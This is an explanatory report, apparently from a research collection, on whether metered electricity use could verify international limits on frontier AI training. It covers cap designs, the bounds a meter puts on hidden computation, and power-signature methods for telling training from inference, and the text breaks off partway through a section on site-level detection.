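# Metered Electricity Use as a Verifiable International Limit on Frontier AI Training

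## What a limit on electricity use would mean

States could restrict the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, by setting a metered limit on electricity. Such training happens in data centres that draw as much power as a town or a city, and electricity companies already meter customers of that size. An international agreement might therefore cap the electricity that goes into AI, and inspectors could check a meter instead of the software on the machines. The main United Nations texts on digital policy, the Global Digital Compact and the Pact for the Future, create no energy caps for AI (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026, *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*).

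### Training, inference and large data centres

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The computer runs a batch of text or images through the model, works out how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

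A frontier training run would take one chip thousands of years, so developers run very many chips at once. For example, a job that keeps 100,000 chips busy for 90 days uses 9 million chip-days, or about 24,600 years on a single chip. Each chip computes its share of the parameter changes, and the chips must combine their shares before training can continue, which favours putting them on one campus with very fast links between them.

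Inference depends less on those links than training does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections between them but only a slow one to the outside world, which could still answer text requests efficiently but could not usefully join a larger training run. Inference also accounts for most AI computation, as much as 80–90% by some estimates that Tanner and colleagues cite. A limit on all AI electricity would therefore mainly restrict work other than training.

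### Power, energy and scale

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 MWh. World and national totals are in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. IT power excludes cooling, so Epoch multiplies it by about 1.2 for the largest cloud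 companies and 1.4 for other operators to estimate the whole facility's peak power, unless it has better evidence about a site.

Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 needs roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts. The largest site in September 2024, Colossus 1, held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since summer 2024.

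A site's capacity can exceed the draw of one training run, because operators divide large sites among many jobs and customers. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart built on Epoch's model database, puts the largest single run to date at just over 100 MW, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3 in 2020. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large training runs can last months without a break, with each server averaging 70–80% of its maximum rated power.

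Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the year's world consumption of 28,600 TWh, a figure from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by half in 2025. The IEA previously projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, and its newest outlook, which Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, projects about 1,000 TWh. The hardware at New Carlisle would use about 9 TWh if it ran at full capacity for a year, a little under 2% of the 2025 total for all data centres. Much of the appeal of metering is that frontier computing is concentrated enough for single sites to show up in world statistics.

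### Three ways to write the limit

An agreement could limit electricity in at least three ways, and they have quite different effects on the same building. Take a site with 130 MW of IT power, enough for 100,000 H100 chips at 1.3 kilowatts each. That was the size of the world's largest site in late 2024 and is roughly the draw of the largest training runs now. At full power all year it uses about 1.14 million MWh, and a 90-day training run at full power uses 280,800 MWh. (At 70–80% of rated power the same 90 days would take 197,000 to 225,000 MWh; the examples below assume full power to keep the arithmetic simple.)

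A power cap limits the megawatts that a site may draw for AI at any moment. Under a 100 MW cap, an operator with machines rated at 130 MW would have to leave nearly a quarter of them idle or slow them all down. Training runs of any size would remain legal but could take longer. The 90-day run would take 117 days if the work done is proportional to the power drawn. The cap may have less effect than this, because machines rated at 130 MW that average 70–80% of their rating draw only 91 to 104 MW. The cap would also need to specify the period over which power is averaged. The IEA reports that the load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so a site could breach a second-by-second cap many times a day while staying well within a cap on its hourly average.

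An energy allowance limits the megawatt-hours that a site, company or state may use for AI over a period, such as a year. If the 130 MW site has 500,000 MWh a year, it can run at full power for 160 days and then must shut down, or it can average 57 MW all year. One 90-day training run at full power would leave enough for about 33 MW of inference over the rest of the year, but not for a second run of the same size. However, an operator that saved one year's allowance for the end of that year and used the next year's at the start could train for 320 days without a break and put a million megawatt-hours into a single model. An allowance for a company or a state covers the total metered use at all its sites, and the holder decides how to divide it among them. Under a national allowance, the government would have to choose which developers got the electricity, or let them trade it.

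The narrowest form is an energy budget for one training run. With a budget of 200,000 MWh, the operator of the 130 MW site must stop training a given model after 64 days at full power. It may then start another, and could complete five such runs a year. Inference is not limited. This version comes closest to what an agreement on frontier training is meant to restrict, but the meter total is no longer enough to show whether the operator complied. Someone has to determine how many megawatt-hours went into each model, and the agreement has to define when one run ends and the next begins, because a developer can always train a finished model further.

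Each version also has to specify a metering boundary, the point where electricity use is measured. The 130 MW in these examples is the draw of the computing hardware. With cooling included, the same site's peak draw at the utility connection could be 156 to 182 MW, using Epoch's multipliers. A 150 MW cap would therefore allow the site to run at full power if it applied to the computing hardware alone, but not if it applied at the utility connection.

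### What a meter is for

Most proposals for international AI agreements aim to control computation, with electricity as a means to that end. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why computation is an attractive point of control. Developers can copy data and algorithms at will, but computation requires physical equipment, which inspectors can find and count and governments can withhold. Metering electricity could serve such an agreement in three ways: by defining the limit, by helping to find undeclared sites, and by checking what declared sites are doing.

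Only the first of these would limit electricity use itself, and none of the better-developed proposals does this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals that set out enforcement or verification in detail. Four of the proposals specify thresholds in FLOP, FLOP per second or number of H100 chips. The other four concentrate on verification methods and leave the threshold open.

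The more popular use of power monitoring is to find undeclared sites, which five of the eight proposals include. The method is to search utility records for a load that stays high and nearly constant day and night. Most commercial buildings do not have such a load, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do. Finding one therefore gives inspectors a reason to look further, but does not prove that anyone is training a model. The search needs the utility's cooperation and works better for large sites than for small ones.

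Everyone knows that a declared site holds AI chips, but the verifier, the outside party that checks compliance, cannot be sure what the chips are computing. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten include off-chip verification, which uses instruments separate from the chips, such as power meters and network monitors. The advantage of a meter on the power feed is that its readings pass through no hardware or software that the data centre's operator controls.

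*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how such a check would work. The operator declares how many operations it ran. The verifier reads the energy used over the same period and compares it with the most that the declared work could have needed, allowing for cooling and idle machines. Only a reading above that figure is suspicious, since undeclared work can add to the total but never reduce it. The check relies on the fact that every operation uses some energy, so the total energy used limits how much work could have been done.

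That check covers only the amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart also consider using power readings to classify workloads, which could distinguish a large training run from permitted work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that operators could add to existing hardware, but notes that these meters cannot verify what is being computed.

An agreement could adopt any one of these uses without the others. It could set its limit in FLOP and use meters only to search for hidden sites, or set its limit in megawatt-hours and rely on human inspectors to find hidden sites. Meters that work badly for one use may therefore still work for another.

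### Measurement, reporting and verification

Regulators call this kind of arrangement measurement, reporting and verification (MRV). Someone measures a regulated quantity, the operator declares it, and an independent party checks the declaration. Some measurement and reporting requirements already exist for data centres. The EU's energy efficiency directive sets indicators for large data centres that include total energy consumption, and legal analysts read the EU's AI Act as requiring developers to report the known or estimated energy consumption of general-purpose models. Beyond that, Tanner and colleagues found that companies have few if any duties to disclose, in a consistent and verifiable way, the energy they use for training.

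Emissions markets and fishery quotas have used all three parts of MRV for decades, among people who stand to gain from false figures. They are therefore a better guide to an electricity limit than any untested design. Emissions markets work more like an electricity limit would, since they cover fixed industrial sites, rely on instruments and fuel records, count emissions by the year and require outside audits. Fishery quotas are closer to the harder cases, because fishing happens out of sight and regulators depend heavily on skippers' own records.

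An electricity limit would restrict an input on the assumption that this will also limit the harm. Some fishery regulators take a similar approach when they limit days at sea or engine power to protect fish stocks. But a megawatt-hour may go towards a dangerous model or towards helping a child with homework. Emissions markets mostly avoid this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a market in tonnes limits the harm itself.

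### The argument in eight premises

The case for an electricity limit on frontier training is a chain of claims, each of which could fail by itself:

1. Electricity use tracks computation closely enough that a ceiling on one is in effect a ceiling on the other.
2. A verifier can tell training from inference and from the other work that a data centre does.
3. Operators report their consumption truthfully, or else auditors catch the false reports.
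4. Meters record all the electricity that reaches the chips, including any that the operator generates for itself.
5. Operators cannot escape the limit by splitting a training run among sites that are each too small for the rule to cover.
6. Operators cannot escape it by moving the work to a country where the rule does not apply.
7. The limit keeps its meaning over the years, even as better chips and software get more out of each megawatt-hour.
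8. A company or state that breaks the limit faces consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

How much each claim matters depends on the form of the limit. A budget for a single training run works only if the verifier can recognise training and so knows which megawatt-hours to count. A cap on a site's total draw does not require this, but it also restricts inference. A company could get around a site cap by splitting its load between sites, since two 65 MW sites would each comply with a 100 MW limit that one 130 MW site would break. Splitting would not help under an annual allowance that covers the two sites' combined use, provided that both are declared. Under national allowances, a data centre that moves between member states counts towards its new host's total, while one that moves to a non-member is no longer counted.

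## How closely electricity use tracks computation

The first premise depends on a conversion rate between megawatt-hours and FLOP. For an honest operator with known chips, anyone can estimate that rate to within a factor of two or three. The estimate is much less reliable for an operator that wants to do more computation than it declares, because the rate depends on operator choices that a power meter does not record.

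### From FLOP to megawatt-hours

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. Chips sit idle for part of a run while they wait for data or for each other, so a large run might achieve 40% of that speed, or 396 trillion. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 70 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kW, the run uses about 91 gigawatt-hours (GWh, each equal to 1,000 MWh) before cooling. The 130 MW site in the earlier examples has 100,000 chips and would finish the run in 29 days.

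Here, the energy divided by the number of operations is 3.3 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation. If every chip and job used the same energy per operation, a limit in megawatt-hours would be equivalent to a limit in FLOP. The table shows how much the total changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Chip-hours (millions) | Energy (GWh) | Days on 100,000 chips |
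|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% of peak speed, 1.3 kW per chip, no cooling | 70 | 91 | 29 |
| The same, at 30% of peak speed | 94 | 122 | 39 |
| The same, at 50% of peak speed | 56 | 73 | 23 |
| H100 at 40%, measured draw of 0.96 kW per chip | 70 | 67 | 29 |
| H100 at 40%, 1.3 kW, plus 20% for cooling | 70 | 109 | 29 |
| H100 at 40%, 1.3 kW, plus 40% for cooling | 70 | 128 | 29 |
| GB200 at 1,048 trillion operations per second, 1.67 kW per chip | 27 | 44 | 11 |
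| GB300 at 1,233 trillion operations per second, 1.89 kW per chip | 23 | 43 | 9 |

The rows for 30% and 50% of peak speed assume that the power draw stays at 1.3 kW. A chip that waits more often draws somewhat less, so the true differences are smaller, but it still draws considerable power while waiting. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed power readings from servers with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. The servers drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test. When 64 of them trained a model the size of GPT-3, they averaged 7.67 kW each, or the 0.96 kW per chip in the table.

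The GB200 and GB300 are newer chips, sold in racks of 72. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports their speeds when training DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. H100s reached 368 trillion operations per second on the same model, close to the 396 trillion assumed above. NVIDIA says a GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, and Lenovo specifies 136 kW of cooling for its GB300 rack. On these figures, the newer chips need less than half as much electricity as H100s for the same training run. The 200,000 MWh budget from the earlier example would allow about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s and 4.7 × 10²⁶ on GB300s. Later chips will presumably allow more.

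Published estimates for real models fall in the same range. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report on an open Swiss language model of that name, estimates that training the larger version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 5 GWh. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 74 GWh, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. It multiplied the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 for the rest of the hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw is lower than peak draw. With the same factors, 70 million chip-hours would take about 89 GWh, including cooling.

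None of these totals came from a meter. The Apertus figure corresponds to 90 days on 4,096 chips at an assumed 560 watts each. The main run logged only about 6 million chip-hours, which would be 3.4 GWh at 560 watts, but that count leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The energy estimate for the model's successor, in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), uses the same method and excludes evaluation, smaller experiments and idle time on reserved chips, all of which a meter at the site would have recorded.

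Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spend on computation for research and development. An annual electricity allowance would also cover experiments, while a budget for a single run would cover them only if the agreement counted them as part of the run.

### Variation between honest runs

The same training job can use different amounts of electricity even on identical chips. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports results from repeatedly training FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model. Four H100s used 116 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over 105 hours. Sixteen H100s finished in 32 hours but used 145 kWh, a quarter more. Thirty-two H100s, with a larger batch of data at each step, used 174 kWh. Developers usually want results soon, so they have a reason to accept the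 higher electricity use.

A verifier could not correct for this with a simple rule. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) also ran standard jobs on growing numbers of H100s. Total energy rose with the number of servers when they adapted a language model to new data, but tended to fall when they trained an image generator. Both results depended on details of the benchmark, such as how often the job paused to evaluate the model.

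Electricity use also depends on the numbers being multiplied. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of this effect. In one, Bhalachandra and colleagues had an A100, an older data-centre chip, multiply matrices of the same size filled with either a fixed value or random values. The random values raised average power by 67% and slowed the calculation by about 4%, so each operation used roughly 74% more energy. Gregersen and colleagues found differences approaching 40% in separate tests. The likely reason, according to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), is that random inputs make more bits flip between one and zero from one calculation to the next, and each flip uses energy.

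Electricity use is fairly predictable for someone who knows what the job is. Newkirk and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates a server's average power from the type of AI model and the number of operations in each training step. Multiplying that power by the length of the run gave energy estimates that were off by about 11% on average for the jobs used to build the statistical model, and by about 5% for four other jobs. Estimates based on the chips' rated power were off by 27%, and those based on the servers' rated power were off by 37%.

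An agreement that set its allowances from servers' rated power would allow more electricity than training uses. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 GWh based on their model, or 68 GWh based on the servers' rated power. The extra 19 GWh could power roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training on H100s.

These predictions estimate the electricity use of a known job. A verifier has to infer the amount of computation from the electricity use, and the operator may have arranged the job to mislead them.

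### Why one power record fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared work could pass their check of declared work against metered energy. Their model of a chip has two parts:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

Overhead is the power a machine draws regardless of the work it does, including leakage current and cooling. The energy per operation comes from transistors switching on and off, and it depends on the number format, the data, where the chip stores the data, and the supply voltage.

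Clock speed is not in this list because a faster clock performs more operations per second without changing the energy each one uses. It matters indirectly, since chips need a higher voltage to run faster and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage varies by about 10% either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 from lowest to highest. A power cap may therefore reduce training speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power. The earlier example, in which a 100 MW cap stretched a 90-day run to 117 days, assumed that speed falls in proportion to power. Chips that run slower at a lower voltage would lose less time, unless the extra hours of overhead cancelled the saving.

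The meter measures only total power, so a verifier cannot tell from it how much computation a chip is doing. Suppose an A100 draws 200 watts above its overhead. It could be performing 91 trillion operations per second at 2.19 pJ per operation, or 182 trillion at 1.10 pJ, and the power reading would be the same. A more precise meter would not help, since Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter throughout.

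To measure the range, they had an A100 multiply large matrices, a task whose exact number of operations they could calculate. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data and storage location, and divided the energy used in each by the number of operations. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25. Number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5. The choice of data accounted for a factor of 1.88, in line with the earlier studies, and storage location for only 1.04.

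They also measured the chip's overhead in several idle states, from a chip that had not yet been used to one that had just finished heavy work. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a 5% measurement error at each end widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts. Over 100,000 chips, that span would come to about 4 MW that a verifier could not confidently assign to either overhead or work.

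### The hidden-compute bound

Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate the hidden-compute bound, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that would be consistent with a power record. They express it as a fraction of the computation the machine could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

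Two limits apply to any hidden work. One is energy. A fair verifier must accept any total that honest work could have produced, so it has to allow for the declared work at its most expensive and for the highest overhead. If the true costs were lower, the difference could have paid for something else. The other limit is capacity, because hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of the two limits:

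β(h) = the smaller of

- h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F)
- (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work's energy per operation lies between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per operation for hidden work. ΔP is the width of the overhead band, F is the peak speed in the declared format, and γ is the peak speed for hidden work divided by F.

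The energy limit rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work used. The capacity limit falls with h and reaches zero when declared work uses all of the machine's capacity. The worst case for the verifier occurs at the value of h where the two limits are equal.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can check the number format of the declared work, here 16-bit. This narrows the range of energy per operation for declared work from 0.786–19.5 pJ to 1.10–2.19 pJ. For hidden work they use 0.51 pJ, the lowest energy per additional operation they measured, which was in an 8-bit format. The A100's published peak speeds are 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit format, so γ is 2.

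With these inputs, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 − 2h. Both equal 1.16 at h = 0.42.

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% of capacity, the declared work runs at 131 trillion operations per second. The verifier's uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation comes to 143 watts, and the overhead band adds 41, for a total of 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.

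A β above 1 means that the amount of hidden work the meter readings cannot rule out is larger than the whole machine could do in the declared format over the entire period. This is possible because the bound allows the hidden work to use a format that runs twice as fast. If the verifier knew that any hidden work used the 16-bit format, as frontier training probably would, β would fall to 0.66. β would be 0.91 if the hidden work used the 8-bit format but the calculation used the speeds the researchers achieved instead of the published peaks.

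The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, and possibly no real schedule reaches it. It assumes that declared work, overhead and undeclared work all used as little energy as possible at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues therefore constructed real cases on another A100. Each case consisted of two ten-second runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, but one run also contained undeclared work. The check accepted undeclared work of up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, though in that case one repeat came within 1% of triggering the alarm. The true worst case for this chip, with a meter and a format check, lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

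Even the lower figure is large at a frontier site. In 29 days, 100,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the A100 result also held for H100s, 41% of that would be about 10²⁶ operations, as many as the entire training run in the worked example.

### What more information adds

A verifier would rarely have to rely on the meter alone. The next table shows Kimpson and colleagues' analysis as they add information or assumptions one at a time.

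| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to those above | β |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and where it stores the data | no figure |
| What the declared work costs, from running it again on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
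| The machine was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The reduction to 0.34 depends on the row above it. If the verifier repeats the declared work without knowing the operator's clock speed, β stays at about 1, because the unknown voltage brings back most of the uncertainty. No method for observing the clock speed is ready for use. A chip could report it, a site could lock it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but each would need development, and the first two would also need some way to stop the operator from tampering.

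The verifier's hardware also has to match the other party's. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and found differences of only 2–3%. They assume a gap of 0.05 pJ per operation between the two parties' machines. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The step to 0.071 relies on the assumption that the operator is doing useful work, rather than on information about the operator. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications by zero, which achieve nothing. The researchers therefore measured parts of a small language model running on real text, and found that each additional operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much. This is a sensible figure for useful work, but they tested only two configurations and do not claim that all useful work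 uses this much energy.

Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If a trusted on-site instrument measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

Whether such values are low enough depends on the size of the site and the length of the period. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at peak speed, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only 3.2% of its capacity. With a β of 0.059, the check would not rule out such a run, and with 0.030 it would only just do so. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the same run would use 32% of a year's capacity, and a β of 0.059 would be easily low enough to rule it out. The same β therefore leaves room for a larger hidden run at a larger site.

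That comparison uses A100 figures for a different chip, and the study has other limits. All the measurements come from one chip model on one computing cluster. The energy readings came from an on-chip counter for which the manufacturer publishes no accuracy figure. A verifier would instead use a meter on the power feed, which would also measure conversion losses and cooling, and so widen the overhead band. The researchers also could not control the chip's clock speed. It stayed within about 3% of a constant value while they measured the energy per operation, but an operator could vary it much more.

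These problems mostly suggest that the bound for real equipment would be higher than 1.16. But the calculation uses only total energy, and the timing of changes in power could give a verifier more information, particularly about whether the work was training. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site, where the operator can choose how to distribute declared work among thousands of chips.

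### What a meter can establish

Metered electricity use can set an upper bound on the total computation done at a site. The bound is the total energy minus the minimum possible overhead, divided by the minimum possible energy per operation. It holds whatever the operator declares, provided that the meter covers all the electricity and the figure for the minimum energy per operation is right.

The ceiling is more useful when the machines run well below full power. An A100 that draws 150 watts has at most 90 watts left after the minimum overhead. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for 177 trillion operations per second, or 28% of the chip's peak speed in the 8-bit format. At the chip's rated maximum of 400 watts, the same calculation gives 667 trillion, which is above its published peak of 624 trillion, so a verifier would learn as much about a site running at full power by counting its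 chips.

The ceiling on how much computation a given amount of electricity could support is also much higher than what an honest training run would perform, because the ceiling has to assume the lowest possible energy per operation, while a real run uses several picojoules. To guarantee that nobody could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, an agreement would therefore have to set its energy limit well below the 91 GWh that an honest H100 run of that size would use, which would prevent some permitted training. A limit of 91 GWh would rely on operators not finding a more energy-efficient way to compute.

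A meter reading cannot show that machines did at least a certain amount of useful work, because they can use electricity without doing any. According to NVIDIA, a feature of its recent systems keeps a chip's power use up when a job stops and then lowers it gradually, to protect the grid from sudden changes. High consumption therefore does not prove that an operator ran the job it declared.

Metering is most conclusive when machines are switched off. A chip with no power performs no operations, so the verifier needs no assumptions about formats, data or voltage. Idle machines are harder to verify because the verifier cannot tell a high overhead from a low overhead plus some hidden work. For this reason, the formula above still gives a β of 0.26 for a chip with no declared work. The servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied draw 1.8 kW each when idle, so 100,000 idle H100s would use about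 22 MW, and a verifier would have to decide how much of that was overhead.

This makes some ways of complying much easier to check than others. Under a 100 MW cap, the operator of the 130 MW site could slow all its chips down or disconnect about 23,000 of them. If it slows them all down, the verifier has to estimate how much computation each chip is still doing. If it disconnects some, a separate meter on the disconnected chips' supply should read almost zero, and the verifier only needs to check that they have no other power source.

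## Telling training from other work by its power draw

An agreement that limits training but permits inference requires a way to tell which a site is doing. Training a large model makes power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, so power readings taken several times a second might distinguish it from inference, which total energy use cannot do.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips calculate separately and then exchange their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, including engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a chip can draw close to its rated maximum power during the calculation and close to its idle power during the exchange. Because all the chips do this together, the whole site's power draw rises and falls too. In readings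 from a large production job on H100s, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second).

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern from published measurements. A typical cycle lasts about one second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. At the 130 MW site in the earlier examples, that would be a drop of 39 MW roughly once a second.

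Inference for many users has no such regular rhythm. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how a server draws a lot of power while it processes a prompt, less while it generates the answer, and less again when idle. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, so servers move between these states more or less independently and their fluctuations largely cancel out. If 10,000 servers each varied by about 1 kW, their total draw would vary by about 10 MW in lockstep but typically by only about 100 kW if they varied independently, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number.

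### Recognising training at a single chip

A chip that trains a model alone has no results to exchange with other chips, but its power draw still differs from that of a chip doing inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI activity, including sorting, copying data and idling. The AI recordings came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

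Their classifier first separated AI from other work, and then training from inference. It classified 97% of recordings correctly, even though they came from models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters at the end of a step. Memory speed limits this update, so power draw dips in a way that it does not during inference. The very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% when only one reading in 256 was kept.

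The inference recordings covered only prompt processing. Serving users also involves generating text, which loads the chip differently, so the 97% figure may not hold for a working inference server.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of Nvidia chip, using only one reading a second. They wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. They used the chips' built-in sensors, which also report temperature, memory use and data transfers. But software under the operator's control reads those sensors, so the operator could falsify the results unless the hardware prevented it.

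### Checking the chip against the operator's declaration

Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that doesn't need such examples. The verifier records the chip's supply current while the chip does the work the operator has declared, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different.

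The study, published in November, used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The monitor learned from recordings of the chip reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It scored five-second windows of new data by how unusual they looked, and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above a threshold. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted bouts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bouts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds.

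The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half hour of inference, which is still compatible with a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, so a verifier would need a much lower rate or would have to monitor only a sample of the chips.

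An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did undeclared work, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Whether that is a fault depends on the agreement. If it requires operators to declare every kind of work, any undeclared work is a reason to ask questions.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would soon notice. Another mistake was much harder to spot. Kimpson fitted the monitor to text generation alone, but set the alarm threshold using recordings that also included idle time. The monitor scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. It then missed all 188 bouts of training and raised no alarm on declared work, so the results looked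 the same as compliance.

Inspectors could find that fault by running known training on the chip, since the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. They would also have to ensure that no training ran during the reference recordings, and to record on several days. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. A commercial operator that serves many models under changing demand would have to declare far more workloads than were run on Kimpson's chip, and the study did not test the method under those conditions.

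### Detecting a training run at the site's meter

Putting probes on individual chips would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 chips. A meter on the supply to a building or a row of racks is easier to install and protect, but it records only the combined power draw of everything it supplies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether the rhythm of a large training run would still stand out in that combined draw. Measurements from real facilities are proprietary, so they simulated the power draw with their own model of inference and Ko and Zhu's model of training.

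In the simulated site, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to narrower tasks, shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the detector had to classify it from five minutes of readings.

A real training rhythm drifts, because one overheated chip or congested link slows every step. The researchers therefore used a method that engineers originally developed to follow changing tones in sonar recordings. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

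score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total jumps along the path) / number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the strength at the chosen frequency and the median strength in that frame. Jumps are changes in frequency from one frame to the next, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz. A training run produces a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with only small jumps. Inference produces scattered peaks, so a path that connects them has to jump a lot. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

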